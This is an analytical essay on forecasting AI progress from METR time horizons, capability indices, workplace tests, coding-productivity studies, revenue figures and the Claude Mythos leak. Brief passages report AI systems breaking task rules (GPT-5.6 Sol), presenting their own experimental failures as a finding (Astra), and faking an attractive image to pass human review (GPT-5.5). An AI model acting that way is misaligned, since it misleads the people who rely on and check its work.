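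Applying the full cut to the starting point would lower the fast forecast from 91.5 hours to 73 and the slow one from 18.1 to 14.5. It would also make the fast trend slightly less steep, because recent models lost more than old ones. Over two years, an 89-day doubling time produces 8.2 doublings. Taking 0.32 off the end leaves 7.9, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days and lowers the fast forecast to about 66 hours. This is the largest effect the correction could plausibly have, but it is small next to the fivefold difference between the trends.

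The new tasks of January 2026 affected some forecasts more than the bug did. They barely changed the doubling time since 2019, which went from 195.8 days to 196.5, so forecasts based on that trend could stay the same. But they shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165.3 days to 130.8, which raises the one-year forecast by half, from 24.6 hours to 36.9, even though no new model had appeared.

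### Where the tasks run out

METR can measure a horizon well only if it has both shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. Few tasks in the newer set take more than 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable.

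When a model's horizon is longer than any task in the suite, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve. Suppose a suite ends with 20 tasks of 16 hours each and β is 0.5. A model that solves 14 of them has an estimated horizon of 52 hours, and one that solves 16 has an estimated horizon of 109 hours. Solving two more tasks roughly doubles the estimate, and a difference of two tasks could easily be due to luck.

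The margin of error for an ordinary benchmark score narrows near 100%, because there is little room left above the score. The interval for a time horizon widens instead, because the data set no upper limit on the length of task the model could complete. Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate. Lee reports that David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

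The interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The horizons alone therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, or by how much.

Scoring rules made the problem worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calculated a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules of the task. The lowest figure must come from counting those runs as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. The range covers more than four and a half doublings, which would take over a year even on the fastest trend. The right treatment depends on what the forecast is for. An employer who wants finished work would presumably count a rule-breaking run as a failure, but someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions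 might not.

Some forecasters now estimate horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest models available in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method assumes that the relationship between scores and horizons stays the same beyond METR's longest tasks. If each doubling took seven points in that range instead of five, a 15-point gain would multiply the horizon by 4.4 instead of 8.

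### Cotra's revision

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months she considered the forecast much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

She had started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. The 118-day trend from the original paper would have given 43 hours, which was above her 80th percentile, and the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54 hours. Looking back, she thought she would have done better to use only the previous year's pace.

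Then METR tested Opus 4.6. Its first estimate, on 20 February, was about 14.5 hours, and the March correction reduced that to about 12. With roughly eleven months of the year left after the model's release, the two figures lead to these forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | From 14.5 hours | From 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 44 hours | 36 hours |
| 118 days | 101 hours | 83 hours |
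| 89 days | 189 hours | 157 hours |

Even the slowest trend now led to a task length well above Cotra's old median. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Reaching 100 hours from the corrected figure requires a doubling about every 108 days, close to the pace of 2025, although the 118-day trend would have been enough from the uncorrected figure.

The new model's score alone would not justify so large a revision. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, the 118-day trend would lead to about 37 hours by the end of the year, inside her original range. Cotra put weight on the individual tasks and didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts and four of them every time. She also cited agents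 that had written a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the agents worked from unusually precise specifications.

She kept another January forecast unchanged, a 10% chance that AI systems would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, meaning that an AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters had told her that this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. She didn't raise it when models could complete much longer software tasks, because she thought they still lacked research judgment and creativity.

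### Very long tasks may be many short ones

Cotra also questioned whether horizons of several weeks are meaningful. A test of 10,000 easy arithmetic problems might take one person 83 hours, but it consists of 10,000 separate 30-second tasks. METR builds tasks that are hard to divide because their parts depend on one another. Such tasks are more difficult to build at longer lengths. Two people can hardly share the work of fixing one failing test, but a month-long software project usually splits into pieces that different people can do.

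If most long projects consist of shorter ones, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. The horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. The two times hardly differ for the tasks METR has used so far, but they could diverge quickly above 20 hours.

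This gives a forecaster a reason to expect the measured task length to grow faster than exponentially. It also makes the usual interpretation of that length less reliable, since going from 100 hours to 200 might require much less new ability than going from one hour to two.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, relies heavily on METR's series. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, by late 2026 models can complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete tasks that take more than a year. In its April 2026 timelines update, the group estimated that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 320 minutes would grow to between 34 and 43 hours in a year. This is about twice the forecast from the original seven-month trend and less than half the forecast from the 89-day trend.

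It revised its timelines again in November 2026, this time because of evidence other than a time horizon. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo then said that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, would be "happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Anthropic had redacted the most important data from the researchers' report, so outsiders couldn't check how well the report supported either statement.

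In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks much of the evidence had been available for months. If so, the November change was partly a delayed reaction to that evidence, and the METR report added less than the size of the change suggests. He puts the chance of a superintelligence that can automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

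### Errors in the human times

Errors in METR's human times affect every horizon estimate. In the original study, people had completed 148 of the 169 tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In the newer suite, only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours have measured times. Human data is therefore most limited for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring current models.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed were too few and too closely connected to METR to represent skilled workers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about how soon AI will replace such workers. This conclusion is too strong if the aim is to forecast the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

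*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. METR uses the average time of successful human attempts and treats it as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those averages and for failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves moved more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because the successful times alone had understated how hard the tasks were for people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a forecast of when models will complete tasks of a fixed length, such as a 40-hour working week, that shift moves the date by about 107 days at the fast rate and about 250 days at the slow one.

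The measured trend could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't published, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has a more basic objection. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into the tasks but denies that human time is a sensible measure of their difficulty. One task, to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes and has a 3,000-word specification. Such a task may be easy for a model for reasons unrelated to how long it takes people, and a model can fail at things that take a person seconds.

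Fithian's results show that, outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and the relationship is close to linear on METR's scale. Human time therefore works as a measure of difficulty for most of the tasks in the suite, but results from this suite can't show whether it works for other kinds of task.

### Success half the time

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so the much shorter 80% horizon is closer to what they need. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours and its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours. On the curve with a slope of 0.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 33 seconds. METR's data could hardly confirm such a figure, because two faulty tasks in a hundred would keep even a perfect model below 99%.

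According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a forecaster could use either to estimate the doubling time. Data from inside OpenAI suggest the rates may not be similar for real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

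An S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives a rough idea of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter, so the 50% point moved much further than the 80% point. Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% values are far below the length of the shortest tasks used here. Still, the same data can support a forecast of rapid or slow growth, depending on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

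### Tasks unlike ordinary work

METR's researchers acknowledged in the original paper that their tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment about what a good result is. Models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change during the work.

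These differences could mean that all the horizons are too long for real work, or that the gap is widening. Naam argues that both are true. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons estimated by converting index scores to METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long.

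Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well might need only a tenth as long. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three to four times, which is five or six months of progress at the 89-day rate. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by shifting the dates, but Naam says the gap grew between June and October because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than METR's trend. The rough curve above supports his claim at 80% but much less so at 50%.

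Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the original paper's authors has defended its central findings against critics of its methods. METR has also changed what it tests. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment.

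In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the first task, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But these ratings don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

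The new tasks also make earlier forecasts harder to check. Cotra's January forecast concerned the kind of software tasks that METR was using then. If METR's end-of-year figure comes from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, a horizon of 60 hours could mean either that her median forecast of 24 hours was too low or only that the test had changed. Testing the same model on the old suite would not settle the question, because that suite has too few long tasks.

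## What revenue, usage and workplace tests add

METR's newer tasks are hard to grade because they call for judgment. Employers and customers make such judgments every day when they decide whether work is good enough and whether a model is worth its price. Data on how people use models at work therefore cover much that benchmarks leave out. But prices, working habits and the supply of chips also affect these data, so the data can change even when the models haven't.

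### Epoch AI's own work as a test

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

In the October round of the same test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the items on the grading rubric, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

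A score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way there, because they may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it tested. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it.

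The share of finished work can also stay near zero while the share of rubric items met rises, for the same reason that exact-match scores jump. The AA-Briefcase benchmark simulates office projects that last several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of rubric items in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

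The November result therefore does not show that progress on real work has stopped, because a model can improve a great deal and still fail a pass-or-fail standard. Epoch's average score has a different problem, which is that a test that drops tasks as models master them will understate progress over time. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If that task had stayed in as a twelfth with full marks, an average of 65% would have become 68%.

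Scores have risen faster on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human evaluators compare the model's work with a professional's and count the projects where the model's is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched, and about eight months later, in July 2026, Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human grading seems essential, because when the evaluators tried AI judges, GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and the flaws showed only in the underlying 3D model.

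### More code than finished software

Companies use AI most heavily in programming and keep the best records there, but even simple usage figures are hard to compare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one report that put the adoption of AI coding tools at 90% in 2025 and another source in which over 70% of developers said they used AI daily in 2026. Usage would appear to fall if the two figures were put in one series, but only because the question changed from adoption to daily use. Such percentages also saturate, since once nine in ten developers use the tools, the figure can hardly rise even if they come to rely on them much more.

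He and colleagues had access to one software company's internal records instead. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which others usually review before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 usage. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the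 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Reverted changes didn't become more common, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though that figure wouldn't capture slower damage to the code.

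Forecasters can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the period, while developers were learning to use the tools more heavily. He and colleagues tested for a jump in output after each release, and also after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. They found an apparent effect for the invented release as large as for the real ones.

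Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Anyone judging by Anthropic's revenue from this customer would therefore have greatly overestimated how much more useful its models had become to the company.

He and his colleagues didn't measure whether the extra code reached anyone outside the company. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched AI users with similar developers and followed both over time. The table shows how much coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to the code), had risen by each generation of tools.

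| Tools | Cumulative rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive coding agents | 140% |
| Autonomous coding agents | 180% |

The 180% rise in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link": people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and those steps hold up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple calculation shows how strong this constraint is. If coding and human work had equal weight at that elasticity, output would be

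output = (0.5 × coding⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human work fixed at 1, raising coding from 1 to 2.8 (a 180% increase) raises output by 24%, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a much better coding model would add almost nothing to released software until AI also took over some of the human steps. Output could then rise quickly, and someone extrapolating from the small gains so far would not predict it.

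### What a fourfold uplift would mean

Productivity gains inside AI companies matter more to forecasts than gains elsewhere, because they can bring the next models sooner. Most public evidence on these gains comes from the companies themselves. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about fourfold, based on a staff survey. Anthropic wrote that it takes the figure seriously and that it fits the company's own experience of the model. But it also wrote that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed.

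Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold uplift would be alarming. It interprets the figure as "serial labor acceleration", which means that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Faster staff alone don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. Redwood Research's rough formula is

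algorithmic progress = (staff speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

It attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The table shows the formula's results if experiment compute stays the same.

| Staff speed | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
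| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

The first row is Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess at the true speed-up. If the ECI would rise by 14 points a year without AI help, the first row implies 16.5 points a year and the second about 25. Accepting the second row would shorten the author's median estimate of the time until an AI can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3, mostly because a fourfold uplift would mean that the models were already much closer to automating the work than the author had thought. The faster progress itself would account for less of the change.

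The last row conflicts with Anthropic's caveat. Ten times a fourfold uplift is 40x, and at 40x the formula gives much more than a doubling. The exponent on staff speed is uncertain, but even at 0.3, which Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, a 40x speed-up would make overall progress about 2.4 times as fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, a doubling requires a speed-up of only about 8x. Either Anthropic has a very different model of AI progress, or its survey measured something other than staff speed.

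The second explanation seems more likely to me, because "four times as productive" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in one day that would have taken her four days by hand. She would truthfully say that this work would take four times as long without AI. But without AI she might have made only the two charts she needed, so the real benefit was much smaller. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. He and colleagues cite early studies of code-completion tools that found modest or no measurable effects, even though developers thought well of the tools.

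A forecaster can still treat the survey as evidence. Suppose they gave a true fourfold speed-up a 5% chance before seeing the survey. They thought the survey had an 80% chance of reporting about 4x if that speed-up were real, and a 30% chance if the truth were nearer 1.5x. Seeing the 4x result should raise their estimate from 5% to about 12%. A survey with a clear definition, answered by people who understood it, would justify a larger revision because it would be much less likely to report 4x if the true speed-up were smaller.

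Redwood Research asked for third parties to run such surveys and interviews. METR's 11-week visit to Anthropic came closer to this, and its estimate that development was very roughly twice as fast is stronger evidence than a survey with no published question. By Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to become 5.3 times as fast for that alone to double all AI progress. But METR based its estimate on well-specified tests, so it doesn't show that staff had become that much faster at everything.

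### Turning revenue into a forecast

Revenue has an advantage over surveys in that customers have to give something up for the product. The AI Futures Project uses it to forecast capability, with the rule of thumb that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. In symbols,

revenue multiple = 10^(points / 15)

points = 15 × log₁₀(revenue multiple)

A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies that revenue grows about 8.6-fold a year. The second formula converts a revenue forecast into a forecast of the index.

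The reported figures don't agree well with the rule or with one another, and none is audited. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it at over $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Clubic reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80x in the first quarter of 2026. The table converts these reports into yearly rates, assuming that the $20 billion applied at the end of 2025.

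| Reported growth | Yearly rate | Index points per year under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $20 billion to $40 billion by mid-August | 3.1x | 7 |
| OpenAI, $20 billion to $70 billion by late September | 5.4x | 11 |
| Rate implied by the index trend | 8.6x | 14 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 80x | 29 |

The two OpenAI rows are very unlikely to both be right under the same definition of revenue, because revenue would have had to grow by about three quarters in under seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the index in October, so a large part of the difference in the two companies' revenue growth must come from something other than capability, such as one company taking customers from the other. Total revenue across developers would be a better input than one company's.

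Even for the whole industry, the rule can't hold for long. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Adding Axios's figure for OpenAI gives about $135 billion. Growth of 8.6x a year would turn this into $10 trillion after two years and $85 trillion after three. The world economy now produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so unless AI made it grow enormously, revenue growth would have to slow within about three years, whether or not the models kept improving.

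#### What distorts revenue

Annualized revenue, or run rate, usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the sales booked over the past year. If monthly revenue grew 8.6x a year, a company with a run rate of $70 billion would have booked only about $31 billion in the last twelve months. At 3x a year, it would have booked about $44 billion. Comparing one year's booked sales with the next year's run rate would make growth look much faster than it was.

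Falling prices work in the opposite direction. In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Two months later, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, as Zvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 scores about eight points higher on the index than Fable 5.1, which under the rule should mean 3.4 times the revenue. At the lower price, customers would have to buy 4.3 times as many tokens to generate that revenue. A model that finishes a task with fewer tokens also brings in less revenue per task, although it is more useful to the customer.

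Supply can hold revenue down even when demand is strong. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. With all of that capacity in use, revenue could grow 8.6-fold only if each unit of capacity earned 1.9 times as much as before. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and says it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A jump in Anthropic's sales might therefore be due only to the arrival of new chips. The strongest models may also earn little because few people can buy them. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and the US government restricted access to Fable 5 for a time in 2026.

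### Slow adoption or flattering scores

Index scores have risen faster than usefulness at work, and there are two common explanations. One is that the models can already do much more than people use them for, and firms need time to change how they work. The other is that benchmarks overstate what the models can do.

The coding studies mostly support the first explanation. In He and colleagues' study, output was 1.5 times the pre-adoption level after three months with the tools and about twice the pre-adoption level after nine. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A firm with mostly old code might therefore gain little from a model that helps its newer competitors a lot. The weak-link result also suggests that human steps, rather than the models' coding ability, hold back releases.

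Slow adoption can't explain why models fell short in Epoch's test, where they received the tasks directly, along with a workspace and the relevant background. They also made mistakes that benchmarks with easily checked answers tend to miss, such as misreading the result of their own experiment. This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate ability for at least some office work. But a model can fall short on this test and still be useful, because employees get feedback and a second attempt, and a draft that meets 65% of the requirements can still save someone time.

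Price may also explain part of the gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and that AI's economic impact will become even more uneven. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 cost over $31 per task, more than 800 times as much as the cheapest model. Their own benchmark therefore covers only fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Results from those fields may be a poor guide to the average office.

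The two main explanations lead to different forecasts if progress on the index slows. If adoption is the bottleneck, output and revenue should keep growing for years as firms catch up with existing models, but if benchmarks overstate ability, growth should slow soon after the models stop improving. Researchers could test this by following workers who use the same model for a year. Their output would keep rising if adoption were the main problem and would soon level off if the main problem were the model's ability.

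## What the Claude Mythos leak told forecasters

A developer's description of a model can reach forecasters before any test result or sales figure. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store because its publishing software made uploads public by default. One was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quotes the draft and the company's reply. Anthropic called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication" but confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it described as "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date". Twelve days later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and published test results, which forecasters can compare with the leaked text.

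### Size, cost and performance in the drafts

Until then, Anthropic had sold its models in three sizes: Haiku, the smallest, then Sonnet and Opus. In the draft, it placed the new model in a fourth tier, "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". This description ranks the model above Opus in size but doesn't include a parameter count. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many parameters an Opus model has, and Li's estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 varied widely with his settings.

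The reports of the leak contain no figure for training compute either. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, but such a guess can be far off, as the secondhand reports on GPT-4 could be. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump in Anthropic's scores, points out that 10²⁷ is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts. The training run for a new tier above Opus could therefore be larger than those for Anthropic's earlier models without being unusually large for the industry.

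The wording on cost was more informative. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be very expensive for customers too. A company has little reason to exaggerate its model's cost in a launch post, and later prices were consistent with the claim. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results from May 2026, puts Mythos Preview's price per token at four to five times that of GPT-5.5. Anthropic had also written that it wanted to make the model much more efficient before a general release. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was double the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*.

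On performance, the draft claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and a position "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Neither Fortune nor The Decoder quotes a score, a benchmark's name or a token budget from it. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also of limited use to forecasters, who already expected the next model to be better. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, ordinary progress from Opus 4.6 in early February to Mythos Preview in early April would be about 2.3 points. Forecasters need to know how much of the gain exceeds that, and the draft gave no way to calculate it.

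### How far such wording should move a forecast

Suppose that before the leak a forecaster gave a 20% chance that Anthropic's next flagship would be at least three months ahead of the trend. Suppose also that Anthropic would use wording this strong 90% of the time if the model really was that far ahead, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule then gives

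chance of a jump = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 = 31%

An increase from 20% to 31% in the probability of a jump is modest. If a jump would add six index points to the model's score, the increase raises the expected score by about 0.7 points, or 17 days of ordinary progress.

The result depends heavily on how often a company praises a model this strongly when it is merely on trend:

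| Chance of such wording without a jump | Chance of a jump after reading it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 22% |

Forecasters have good reasons to doubt the top row. Steady progress alone makes almost every flagship the most capable model its developer has built. Developers can also choose to include only the tests with the largest gains in a launch post. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised a massive jump from an unreleased model codenamed "Spud", and that both companies planned to sell shares to the public later that year. A forecaster could estimate the figure by collecting old launch posts and counting how often on-trend models got similar praise.

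Repeated reports of the same text add almost no evidence, because they all depend on what one company wrote about its own model. Someone who treated three articles about the draft as independent would multiply the odds by 1.8 three times and arrive at 59%. Copies of the drafts that appeared online matched Fortune's account, which was further evidence that the drafts were genuine, but not that the model was strong. The two versions, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara, described the same model, since the Capybara version still had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle and the rest of the text was the same.

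Anthropic's confirmation established that the model existed. It was much weaker evidence about performance, because it came from the same company as the leaked draft, with the same interest in sounding impressive. The spokesperson's claim of "meaningful advances" was also milder than the draft's "dramatically higher scores". If Anthropic would have given such a confirmation 95% of the time with a jump in performance and 85% of the time without one, the confirmation would raise the forecast only from 31% to 33%.

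Anthropic's plan to restrict access deserves more weight than the adjectives it used to describe the model, because a company loses sales when it holds back a product. But the draft also said the release would be slow because the model was expensive to run, so a shortage of chips could have led to much the same plan.

Forecasters could learn much more from the leak about timing. Anthropic had finished training the model, had early customers testing it, and had already laid out the announcement as a web page with a publication date. Forecasters should have become almost certain that Anthropic would announce a new flagship by the end of April.

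### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, introduced the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of the benchmarks and models appear in both datasets, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with one from Epoch.

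A week and a half later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared both new models with the earlier trend. A straight line through the eight models that had set its internal record, up to Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. Dividing by the slope turns these into time:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

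1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or just under one month

Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's lead to be within the trend's normal error. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company publicly admitted Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, which it was holding back.

The five-month figure is fairly uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help estimate its score precisely. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

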